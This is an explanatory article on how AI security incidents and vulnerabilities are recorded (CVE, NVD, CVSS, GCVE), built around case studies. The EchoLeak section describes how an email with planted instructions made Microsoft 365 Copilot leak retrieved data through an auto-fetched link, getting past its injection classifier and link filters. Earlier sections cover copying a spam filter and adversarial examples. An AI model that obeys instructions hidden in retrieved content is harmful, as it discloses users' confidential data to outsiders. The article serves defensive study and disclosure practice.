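# Taxonomies for reporting AI security incidents, and how they relate to software vulnerability databases

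## How software vulnerabilities and security incidents are recorded

An AI security incident is an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. For example, an attacker might copy a company's model, or plant text in an email that makes an AI assistant hand over its user's files. Taxonomies for reporting these incidents are agreed sets of categories and fields that let different organisations describe, compare and count incidents in the same way. Their designers have borrowed much from software security, which has kept a shared public list of vulnerabilities since 1999. Software security also has ways of reporting incidents, but these are separate from the list and work quite differently. A flaw that became public in December 2025 shows how most of these systems work.

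### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit, incident

React is a software library for building websites. One of its features, React Server Components, lets a page in a browser call functions that run on the website's server. The browser sends the call as a web request, and React decodes it on the server. On 29 November 2025, a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, reported that the decoding was unsafe. According to React (2025), an attacker with no account on the site could send a specially made request and make the server run code of their choice. The flaw was soon nicknamed React2Shell, a name that could refer to any of four things.

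The flaw in React is an instance of a weakness type, a general mistake that occurs in many kinds of programs. Here the mistake is rebuilding data structures from input that an outsider controls without first checking that input properly. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types, lists it as CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data".

The vulnerability is the instance of that mistake in four releases of React, and its identifier is CVE-2025-55182. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) similarly define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether or not anyone has done so yet.

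An exploit is a working method of attack, usually a piece of code. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, dates the first real public exploit to about 30 hours after the flaw was announced. An update in Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirms that working code was available by the afternoon of 4 December, US Eastern time.

An incident occurs when somebody exploits a vulnerability. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national response team, describes a website whose operators learned of a break-in from a visitor. The attackers had replaced the page with a warning, in four languages, that the site was vulnerable to CVE-2025-55182 and needed patching at once. By 8 December, at least 30 organisations had been compromised through the same flaw, according to ThaiCERT's *“React2Shell” Vulnerability Actively Exploited;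 Over 77,000 Servers at Risk Worldwide* (2025).

So one vulnerability led to dozens of incidents. Many vulnerabilities lead to none, and a thief who logs in with a stolen password causes an incident without exploiting a software vulnerability. Vulnerabilities and incidents therefore need separate lists.

### From private report to patch

Davidson sent his report to Meta, the company that developed React, through its bug bounty scheme, which rewards researchers for reporting flaws. Meta's researchers confirmed the problem the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was checking it with hosting companies. On 3 December the team released the fix and announced the flaw together. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the people who can repair the product, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before a fix is available.

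The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program exists to give vulnerabilities shared names, including the one used in the announcement. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the programme to 1999. The non-profit MITRE maintains it, with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. MITRE and organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. CNAs include software companies, open-source projects, researchers and national response teams, each working within an approved scope. Many assign identifiers to flaws in their own products, as Meta did here.

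Suppliers usually decide first whether a flaw in their product gets a CVE identifier. They know the product best, but they may also have the most reason to say that nothing is wrong. The CVE Program's rules require anyone who wants an identifier to go first to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is often the product's maker. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines, or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation (a "Root") must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier, again within 72 hours. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can dispute it.

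According to the copy of the record published by the Luxembourg-run database GCVE (2025), Meta reserved the number on 8 August 2025, more than three months before Davidson's report, and assigned it to React2Shell on 2 December. CNAs can reserve numbers before they need them, so a reservation date doesn't show when a flaw was discovered.

Under the rules, CNAs should assign separate identifiers to two problems that developers could fix independently, but must assign a single identifier to products that are vulnerable because they share the same code. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, depends on the vulnerable React packages and at first had its own identifier, CVE-2025-66478. The programme's records now mark that identifier as rejected, which is consistent with the rule on shared code.

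Records on the CVE list pass to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. The React2Shell record appeared there 35 minutes after its publication. NIST's analysts then "enrich" the records they select, using only public material. They sort the references, assign a CWE type, add a severity score if one is missing, and attach standard machine-readable product names from the Common Platform Enumeration scheme. A company's scanning tool can compare those names with a list of the company's installed software. Meta's React2Shell record named three React packages, while NIST's entry named React itself and dozens of releases of Next.js, which suggests how much work goes into identifying affected products.

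The vulnerability remained on each website until its operators installed a fixed version, and ThaiCERT reported on 8 December that more than 77,000 exposed internet addresses still lacked the patch.

### What a record contains

A CVE record requires little information. It must name at least one product as affected or possibly affected, with details such as the supplier, version or date. It must describe the vulnerability in English prose, but the description can be short. Meta's description of React2Shell is two sentences long. The record must also give the vulnerability's type or cause, preferably as a CWE entry, although since August 2026 a CNA may temporarily leave the type open if it can't yet determine one. Finally, the record must link to at least one public source other than itself, because a CVE record is not allowed to be the first place where a vulnerability becomes public.

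The minimum doesn't include a severity score, but Meta supplied the maximum score of 10.0. Meta used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates scores from eight base metrics.

| Base metric | What it measures | React2Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How near the attacker must get | Network (can attack remotely) |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack depends on special conditions | Low |
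| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else must do something first | None |
| Scope | Whether damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component | Changed (it can) |
| Confidentiality | How much the attacker can read | High |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High |
| Availability | How much the attacker can put out of action | High |

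Each value has a fixed weight. The system multiplies the first four weights by a constant to get an exploitability score of about 3.9 (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85). The three kinds of damage each have a weight of 0.56 when rated high. These weights combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or about 0.915, which a further formula converts to an impact score of 6.0. When the scope changes, the system adds the two scores, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and caps the result at 10. React2Shell would have scored 10.7 without the cap, or 9.8 if the scope had been unchanged.

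The base metrics describe the flaw itself, not whether anyone is exploiting it. CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) records exploitation. CISA added React2Shell on 5 December, two days after disclosure, with a deadline of 12 December for action and a note that ransomware campaigns had used it. KEV is the part of the vulnerability system that comes closest to recording incidents. An entry shows that attacks have happened, but it does not identify the victim, describe the sequence of events or measure the harm of any individual attack.

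### How incidents travel

NIST defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. An actual or imminently threatened violation of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy also counts. The wording is similar to CVE's definition of a vulnerability, but an incident requires something to have happened. An imminent threat is enough, even if no damage has been done.

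An organisation that discovers a break-in usually turns to a response team, either its own or a national one such as JPCERT/CC. It may warn others in its industry through a sector sharing group, and the law may require it to notify a regulator. Much of this happens in confidence, because the victim has to consider its customers and possible lawsuits, and because the details could help another attacker. The CVE list gives each vulnerability one number, but no worldwide public list does this for incidents, and teams number their own cases. DIVD (2025), a Dutch group that looks for vulnerable systems and alerts their owners, opened case DIVD-2025-00042 for its work on React2Shell. The number identifies DIVD's response, which covers many systems, and has no meaning in another team's records.

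Response teams do share some classification schemes. VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, was developed at the telecoms company Verizon. It describes an incident by its actor (who did it), action (what they did), asset (what they did it to) and attribute (which security property was affected). In VERIS terms, the Japanese case involved an outside actor who hacked a web server and damaged its integrity. European response teams have a simpler scheme, the Reference Security Incident Taxonomy, which sorts cases into broad classes such as malicious code, intrusion, fraud and loss of availability. It also has a class for systems that are merely vulnerable, which is useful for sorting incoming reports, but a researcher who counts every case as an attack will overcount attacks.

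### What the design takes for granted

React suits the CVE system very well. It is an identifiable product with numbered versions, so developers can check their version number to tell whether they are affected. Its behaviour is reproducible, so the same request sent to the same version has the same effect. It also has an owner who can change the code and send the change to everyone.

The rules apply these conditions with different degrees of strictness. Every record needs a product, but not always a version. Some software runs only on its supplier's servers, where customers have no version to check, so CNAs can identify the product by date and must attach the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Reproducibility is customary rather than required. CNAs need "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, which may fall short of a demonstration, but the people who have to fix the software want one. At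 a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Stig Palmquist, speaking about the burden on open-source maintainers, asked for reports with just enough detail to understand and reproduce the problem.

A vulnerability can be recorded even if the product has no owner. CNAs should assign a number whether or not a fix is available, and they can do so for flaws in products that no longer receive fixes. But a missing owner makes the process slower and less certain. Daniel Larson of CISA told the same forum that AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifier. The counting rule also depends on the idea of a fix. If nobody can tell whether two problems have separate repairs, nobody can tell whether they are one vulnerability or two, and under the rules they get one number. This convention is tolerable while such doubts are rare. The rules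 bar CNAs from refusing a number solely because the technology is AI, but that doesn't make it easier to count vulnerabilities in an AI model's behaviour.

### The system in 2026

The immediate problem is the volume of CVE records. NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog dating from early 2024.

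On 15 April 2026 NIST therefore stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritises vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, in software that the US federal government uses, and in "critical software" as a presidential order defines it, such as programs that run with elevated privileges. NIST still adds other records to the NVD, but labels them "lowest priority" and sets no date for enriching them. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already given one. Users can ask for exceptions by email. Without enrichment, the quality of a record depends on the CNA that wrote it, so a record for an AI library with few government users could easily contain little more than the required minimum.

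Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the July forum that CVE solves a naming problem, that the increase in names partly reflects more organisations reporting, and that only a small fraction of vulnerabilities ever need urgent action. His argument seems right, and it is a reason not to read the growth figures as a measure of risk. The growth still means more work, because someone has to validate each report before it can become a record. Participants in the forum's live poll described sharply higher workloads and little relief from automation, though people who sign up for an event on this subject are probably not a representative sample.

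A memo that became public in 2025 warned that funding for the CVE Program was about to end. Chris Gibson, who heads FIRST, an international alliance of incident response teams, discussed the memo in Infosecurity Magazine's interview *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* (2026). He said CISA staff had since told him categorically that the programme was well funded and would remain so, but he still wanted it to have more than one funder. He also welcomed a decision by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to take a senior coordinating role within the programme, because he had feared that ENISA's own European database would diverge from it.

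GCVE, one of the alternatives that appeared in 2025, takes decentralisation much further. It launched on 16 April 2025 (*Global CVE Allocation System Announced*, 2025) and is operated by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Each participating authority receives its own number and then issues identifiers without asking anyone, in the recommended form GCVE, authority number, year, serial number. Authority 0 stands for the CVE Program, so existing records carry over, and React2Shell, for example, is GCVE-0-2025-55182. The GCVE directory of authorities includes Red Hat, Ericsson, Swisscom and the EU's vulnerability database.

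Dulaunoy (2026), one of the people behind the project, explains its reasoning in *GCVE*. Authorities must be open about how they work but needn't follow a common disclosure policy, and users choose which authorities to trust. Besides a vulnerability, a GCVE record can hold a correction, a repair or a statement that a particular service is exposed. A claim that a vulnerability has been exploited is recorded separately, with a named source and a level of confidence. For React2Shell the source is CISA and the confidence is 80%, a cautious figure for a flaw that had by then been used in ransomware campaigns. This looser idea of a record has already attracted designers of AI reporting schemes, including those of AICIE, a format for exchanging AI incident reports. As Gibson worried, defenders have several publishers and several sets of identifiers to follow, and under GCVE each defender must decide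 whose records to believe.

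## Two early filings: a copied email filter and a flaw shared by all gradient-trained classifiers

Machine-learning flaws reached these systems years before the present backlog. Two were published eleven days apart in March 2020. MITRE gave a CVE identifier to a vulnerability in one company's email filter. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure between researchers and suppliers, published a note about a much broader flaw, in the standard method for training neural networks, and gave it only an internal number.

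### Copying a filter from its scores

Proofpoint sells a filter that scores incoming email for signs of spam. The filter wrote some of those scores into each message's header, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Outsiders could sometimes read the scores by writing to an address that didn't exist, because some customers' mail servers bounced the message back with the header attached. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that collects such scores and trains a "copy-cat" model on them.

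MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication* describes the general method. An attacker queries a private model many times, records its outputs, and trains a separate model to reproduce them. This takes far fewer queries if the model returns scores instead of only verdicts. Suppose a filter adds up a weight for each word. If a blank message scores 1.0 and a message containing only "invoice" scores 1.4, then "invoice" has a weight of 0.4, and one message per word is enough to recover the whole filter. A sender who sees only "deliver" or "block" needs many more attempts to find the boundary between the two. Real filters are more complicated, so a copy of one is approximate, but it still lets an attacker test thousands of drafts in private and send only the most promising.

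In MITRE's record for this flaw, *CVE-2019-20634*, the fields for vendor, product, version and problem type all read "n/a". Only the description names the product, as "Proofpoint Email Protection through 2019-09-08". The Spanish cybersecurity institute's version of the entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), has a machine-readable product name and lists that date as the last affected version. But the date probably has nothing to do with a release. Ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding*, an index page for the researchers' code, dates the repository to 01:51 UTC on 9 September 2019, which was still the evening of 8 September in the United States. Proofpoint said that all versions were affected.

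The weakness type is also a poor fit. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison". That type is for code that compares two things wrongly, which isn't what happened here. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, classes the same case as an "Adversarial Example", which fits the attacker's final aim but leaves out the copying.

The severity score is 3.7 out of 10, which is low. It reflects only a small loss of confidentiality, because the attacker learns something about the filter. It includes no loss of integrity, although the description ends with an attacker aiming to deliver malicious emails, which would mean the filter makes wrong decisions. Rating integrity "low" instead of "none" would raise the score to 4.8, which is medium.

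In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint disputed how useful a copy would be. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores for each recipient, and Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. The copied score was an interim figure that didn't directly determine whether a message was blocked. These are fair reasons to rate the severity low, but they don't contradict the finding that outsiders could copy part of the filter.

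Proofpoint offered no patch. It advised customers to turn on a setting that rejects mail for unknown addresses before it can bounce. Customers could also remove the header, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective. Proofpoint's severity rating lists the remedy as a temporary fix. The record is untidy, and the title of Proofpoint's page transposes two digits of the identifier. The record is still useful, because customers can tell from it whether they have the product, which settings to change and whom to call.

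### A flaw with no product

CERT/CC published its note, VU#425163, on 19 March 2020 and last revised it that June. The note concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph. An attacker who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained by gradient descent can make it choose a wrong label.

Gradient descent sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The training program measures the model's error on some examples, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats. An attacker can apply the same calculation to the inputs of a trained model to find which direction of change in each input would increase the error. An input with small alterations chosen this way to produce a wrong label is called an adversarial example.

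A linear classifier with four inputs can show the effect. Its inputs are the brightness of four pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and labels the image "stop sign" if the total is positive. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount.

| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Contribution | Altered brightness | Contribution |
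|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.30 | −0.90 | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| **Total** | | | **0.30** | | **−0.10** |

The total drops below zero, so the stop sign loses its label. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker can shift the total by at most ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, here 0.05 × 8 = 0.40. That sum grows with the number of inputs. In an image of 10,000 pixels with weights of average size 2, changing each pixel by 0.001, too little to see, can shift the total by 20. Ordinary totals usually grow more slowly, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

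The attacker needs to know the weights, or at least their signs, and can estimate them from a copied model. The two filings are connected because attackers often copy a filter to prepare to fool it.

CERT/CC's examples include spectacle frames that make a facial recognition system identify the wrong person, and stickers on a closed road course that made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. Known attacks took between seconds and weeks of computing time. The note's formal definition is too loose. It requires the difference between the original and altered inputs to be below "some arbitrary ε", which a reader could take to mean any ε, however small. In the four-pixel example, the label can't change unless at least one pixel changes by more than 0.0375 (0.30 ÷ 8). Anyone testing a real system needs to know how large a change to test for.

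Most of the usual fields could not be filled in. CERT/CC called the advisory generic and notified no vendors. No version number applies, because gradient descent is a mathematical procedure that many libraries implement, and companies tend not to disclose which algorithms they use. No patch exists. CERT/CC recommended adversarial training, which means adding altered inputs to the training examples, and said that this makes attacks significantly harder but does not rule them out. It also recommended surrounding the model with other safeguards. The note's severity table shows a base score of 0 only because every metric was left blank.

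Blaming gradient descent is itself debatable. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) cites research reporting that decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, which developers don't normally train that way, are also easy to fool. The weights in the example above didn't come from any training. CERT/CC acknowledged that other kinds of machine-learning system can fail and deliberately kept the note narrow, but the problem isn't confined to one training method.

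### If the note had received a CVE identifier

Three of the note's four authors took up this question later in 2020. Their paper, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), applied the CVE rules of the time to VU#425163 one by one.

Under those rules, an issue had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one. Gradient descent has no owner, and treating the people who published the basic version for neural networks in the late 1980s as its "vendor" seemed a poor fit. But the rules also said an issue should count if it violated a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggested that an acceptable error rate could serve as such a policy, and an attacker who can cause errors at will would violate it.

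They then had to decide how many identifiers to assign. A flaw in a shared specification got a single identifier unless the specification could be implemented securely, in which case each product that failed to do so needed its own. For example, floating-point arithmetic, the standard way for computers to handle fractions, has known errors that careful programmers can avoid, so the faults belong to individual programs. But nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so by the letter of the rules, VU#425163 qualified for one CVE identifier.

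Several analysts at CERT/CC disagreed and thought the flaw belonged among weakness types. They pointed out that it had no owner, and that many models never receive input from an attacker, so the training method alone doesn't show that a system is exploitable. They also worried that many organisations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, when in this case there would be nothing to install. Spring and colleagues left the disagreement open, unsure whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

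The researchers struggled to score the flaw with CVSS, which requires a "reasonable worst case". This is hard to bound for an algorithm with so many possible uses. An attacker might act remotely, without an account or anyone's help, and a misled driving system might crash the car. Those assumptions give a score of 10.0, the same as React2Shell, though the flaw may be harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs. The researchers suspected that the problem was with CVSS, which already had critics in medicine and robotics.

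Coordinated disclosure also fitted poorly, because adversarial examples had been public for years and nobody had a list of the products that used each algorithm. Jailbreaks that work on several language models at once raise a similar problem. Machine-learning researchers also often published attacks without warning, and Spring and colleagues thought they were almost certain to clash with security teams. Even after an announcement, ordinary scanning tools probably couldn't find the affected systems. The identifier might then have no practical effect, or might tell owners about a danger they couldn't remove. Spring and colleagues still saw some value in telling owners, who might reconsider whether the system was worth the risk.

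Assigning identifiers to trained models instead of algorithms would solve part of the problem, because a trained model is a versioned file that somebody released. Spring and colleagues gave the example of a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two widely used image-recognition models. A record about those models could include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that works in infrared is harder to make. A possible precedent is CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". But when Spring and colleagues wrote, an attacker who knew a model's defences could fool any existing trained model, so each new release would have an open vulnerability from the start. They expected at most several hundred such records a year, but that was before large language models and their many modified copies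 became widespread.

CERT/CC has since had more practice with AI reports. In 2023 its parent, the Software Engineering Institute, set up a dedicated AI response team. The team's leaders presented their experience at a security conference the next year, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). CERT/CC also wrote a white paper in 2024, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. In a GitHub post, *CVD for AI/ML* (ahouseholder, 2024), Allen Householder, who co-wrote both the 2020 note and the 2020 paper, asked for AI guidance that would build on the 2020 paper. He thought it might be a special topic in CERT/CC's general disclosure guide, as connected household devices and the like already were, and later offered the white paper as material for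 it. This suggests that the group now thinks AI needs adjustments to ordinary coordinated disclosure rather than a separate process.

Researchers would need to adjust too. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that published machine-learning attacks tend not to account for practical obstacles such as changing light or getting access to the system, and that disclosures should include a working exploit more often. A working exploit would also help with the problem that worried CERT/CC's analysts, because it ties a general flaw to a system that somebody owns.

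### Other flaws shared by a whole class

An obvious reply to those analysts is that the CVE list already includes flaws shared by whole classes of products. CVE-2014-3566 concerns a protocol for encrypting web traffic, and CVE-2019-9506 concerns Bluetooth. Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors from several makers, also received identifiers. Coordinating them was difficult enough that CERT/CC's Art Manion testified to the US Senate about the lessons in July 2018, according to a list of talks and publications kept by Householder. The closest parallel is CVE-2004-2761, for MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Attackers can construct two different files with the same fingerprint, and patching any one program doesn't prevent this.

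The reply is right that the rules don't exclude a flaw just because it is widespread or mathematical. But in each of these cases, people could act on the identifier. Standards bodies maintain the protocols and could revise them, and a small number of manufacturers could issue updates and redesign their chips. MD5 has a published standard, and although nobody could repair it, developers could switch to stronger fingerprint algorithms. Gradient descent has no maintainer, and developers have no safe substitute, since the other common kinds of model can be fooled as well. A CVE identifier for it would have stayed open indefinitely on a large share of the world's AI systems, and their owners couldn't have learned from it which ones were in danger.

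The analysts therefore seem to have had the stronger argument. The flaw behind VU#425163 works like a weakness type, and an attack on a particular product can be an instance of it. CWE already had an entry for adversarial inputs in 2020. Individual products can still have their own CVE records, as Proofpoint's does. A secure training method would change this conclusion, because every product that failed to use it would then need its own identifier under the rules that Spring and colleagues applied.

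## EchoLeak: a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot that received a CVE record

Prompt injection, like the flaw in gradient-trained classifiers, affects AI systems from many companies, but an instance of it in one product can have its own CVE record. On 11 June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, had discovered that an outsider could make Copilot disclose confidential data by emailing an employee. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

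### How an email could direct the assistant

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the material the employee has permission to read and copies relevant passages into a prompt with the question. A language model then writes an answer from the whole prompt.

The model receives the question, the company's documents and any outside emails as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, contrast this with SQL injection, an older attack in which an outsider slips database commands into a program's input. Programmers can stop SQL injection by checking that the input has the expected structure, but ordinary language has no such structure to check. A request in an email looks much the same whether the sender meant it for a colleague or for the assistant. An attack is called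 an indirect prompt injection when the attacker's text reaches the model through material that the system retrieves.

The attacker in EchoLeak needed only an employee's email address, not an account at the organisation or access to Copilot. The attacker sent the employee an email containing instructions for the model. If the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the search could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The model then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details from the prompt into a web address in its answer. The employee's app automatically contacted that address while displaying the answer, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

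According to Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attack could expose anything in the model's context, such as the chat history and the documents Copilot had just fetched. The context held only some of what the employee could read, but the attacker could have the model pick out the most sensitive part.

Several trust boundaries failed. Microsoft's classifier for blocking prompt injections let the email through. Nothing stopped an outsider's text in the prompt from directing what the model did with internal documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and considers it the core of the attack. A filter for external links in the model's output missed some of them, and the app's list of approved web domains included a Microsoft service that forwarded requests to other sites.

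The two failures that let data out are common web security problems with standard fixes. The failure inside the prompt is harder to fix. Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling outside text and telling the model never to obey it, but this still depends on the model following that instruction. Keeping outside text completely separate from internal documents would be safer but would make Copilot less useful.

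Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" attack on a major AI application, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. Most of its techniques were older. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, that let a malicious email make Copilot gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click the link for that attack to work. In a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that he had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He attributes them to systems that combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

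### The record, field by field

GCVE (2025) publishes a copy of the record together with what other organisations have added to it.

| Field | Entry for EchoLeak | Meaning for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Identifies the service |
| Version | "-" | No version or date to check |
| Weakness type | CWE-74, injection | A broad family of errors |
| Severity | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the NVD | Critical or high, depending on the source |
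| Reference | Microsoft's advisory, tagged "patch" | Nothing to install |
| Tag | "exclusively-hosted-service" | No action needed |
| Exploitation | "None", added by CISA | No known attacks |

The CVE description is a single sentence about "Ai command injection" that discloses information over a network, with no mention of emails, retrieval or links. Microsoft described another Copilot flaw in very similar terms that October (STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025) and a third in May 2026 (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-42827*, 2026). The descriptions contain too little detail to show whether the first repair was incomplete or the later flaws were unrelated.

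The record's weakness type has changed since publication. INCIBE's copy, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), last modified that August, lists CWE-77, command injection. The record now lists CWE-74, a broader type for programs that fail to neutralise "special elements" in text they pass to another component. In a database query, those elements include characters such as quotation marks, which a program can make harmless. An English sentence contains no equivalent, so CWE-74 implies a fix that isn't available. Ravia argues for more specific categories, pointing out that engineers could design a defence against "stack overflows" once that kind of memory error had its own name.

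Ravia also describes the main attack as a chain of three separate vulnerabilities, but Microsoft gave the whole chain one identifier. The flaws in the link filter and the list of approved domains probably qualified for their own identifiers, since developers could fix them independently. A single identifier is easier for customers to follow, but it makes counts of AI vulnerabilities harder to interpret.

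The dash in the version field is understandable, because all customers use the same copy of the service, but Microsoft could have given a date instead. By Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May. Without a date in the record, a customer who wants to search old logs for suspicious emails can't tell from it which months to search.

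The "patch" in the reference is therefore a change that Microsoft had already made. The release of the React2Shell fix started a race between attackers and website operators. EchoLeak had no such race because Aim Labs kept the details private until Microsoft had completed the repair. But the repair took about four months, compared with four days for React. Aim Labs had reported the flaw in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and Ravia knew of no setting that would have protected customers in the meantime.

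Some automated systems don't account for repairs like this. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. More than a year after the repair, GCVE's copy still showed about 7% for EchoLeak, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities. People may well keep trying the attack, but Microsoft has fixed the service.

### Why Microsoft publishes records for services it has repaired

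Until recently, Microsoft would probably not have published the CVE record for EchoLeak. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) cites a 2019 CVE rule that allowed identifiers for cloud vulnerabilities when customers or other companies had to take action. Cloud operators generally thought that customers didn't need to be told about a vulnerability if they had no update to install.

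Security researchers objected to this practice. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft* reports that Amit Yoran, head of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of "silently" patching flaws that his researchers had found in its Azure cloud. He said anyone using the affected service could have exploited them.

In June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would publish CVE records for critical cloud vulnerabilities whether or not customers had to act. Under CVE rules that had just changed, CNAs should publish a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone else needed to act or assess a risk. Microsoft stressed that either condition was enough. It also added a filter so customers could hide records that required no action from them. An alert from the University of Hong Kong, *Critical 10/10 Microsoft Cloud Security Vulnerability Confirmed*,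 credits Google with similar openness about cloud flaws.

A record like EchoLeak's can still affect a customer's decisions. An organisation that learns what an email could do may limit which files Copilot can search, or choose a different supplier. Microsoft's one-sentence description gives too little detail for either decision, so the link to Aim Labs' research is probably the most useful part of the record.

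### From the vector to the score

A CVSS vector is a string of letters that lists the value chosen for each metric. Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak has the same first four values as React2Shell's, and therefore the same exploitability score, 3.89. The NVD's analysts agreed with Microsoft on those four values but chose different ones for scope and integrity.

The weights for the three kinds of damage combine into one number, D, as they did for React2Shell. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the impact score is 6.42 × D if the scope is unchanged and 7.52 × (D − 0.029) − 3.25 × (D − 0.02)¹⁵ if it has changed. A changed scope also adds 8% to the final sum.

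| Step | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability | None (0) | None (0) |
| Combined damage, D | 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657 | 0.560 |
| Impact | 4.72 | 3.60 |
| Impact + exploitability | 8.60 | 7.48 |
| After the 8% increase | 9.29 | does not apply |
| Score, rounded up | **9.3 (critical)** | **7.5 (high)** |

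Scope accounts for most of the gap. Changing it alone would raise the NVD's score to 8.6, and counting the small loss of integrity would add the remaining 0.7.

Scope is hard to judge for an assistant that reads from other programs. The damage spread from one component to another if Copilot, the mailbox and the file store count as separate components, but not if Microsoft 365 counts as a single system. In comments on other vulnerabilities, NVD analysts have marked scope as unchanged because they couldn't identify a security boundary that the attack crossed. They may have reasoned the same way here, since Microsoft's description mentions no boundary. Aim Labs' account describes one between outside email and internal documents, and the attacker also controlled part of Copilot's answer. Microsoft's higher score seems better justified on that evidence. However, similar descriptions haven't led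 to consistent scores. STAR Labs lists the October 2025 flaw at 9.3, with the same values as Microsoft's for EchoLeak, and the May 2026 flaw at 7.5, with the same values as the NVD's.

Microsoft and the NVD also both chose "none" for user interaction, although the attack worked only after an employee asked Copilot something. If that counts as interaction, Microsoft's score falls to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5.

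### What the formula leaves out

FIRST, which maintains CVSS, describes the base metrics as qualities that are "constant over time and across user environments", but the danger of a vulnerability in an AI assistant depends on several things that vary.

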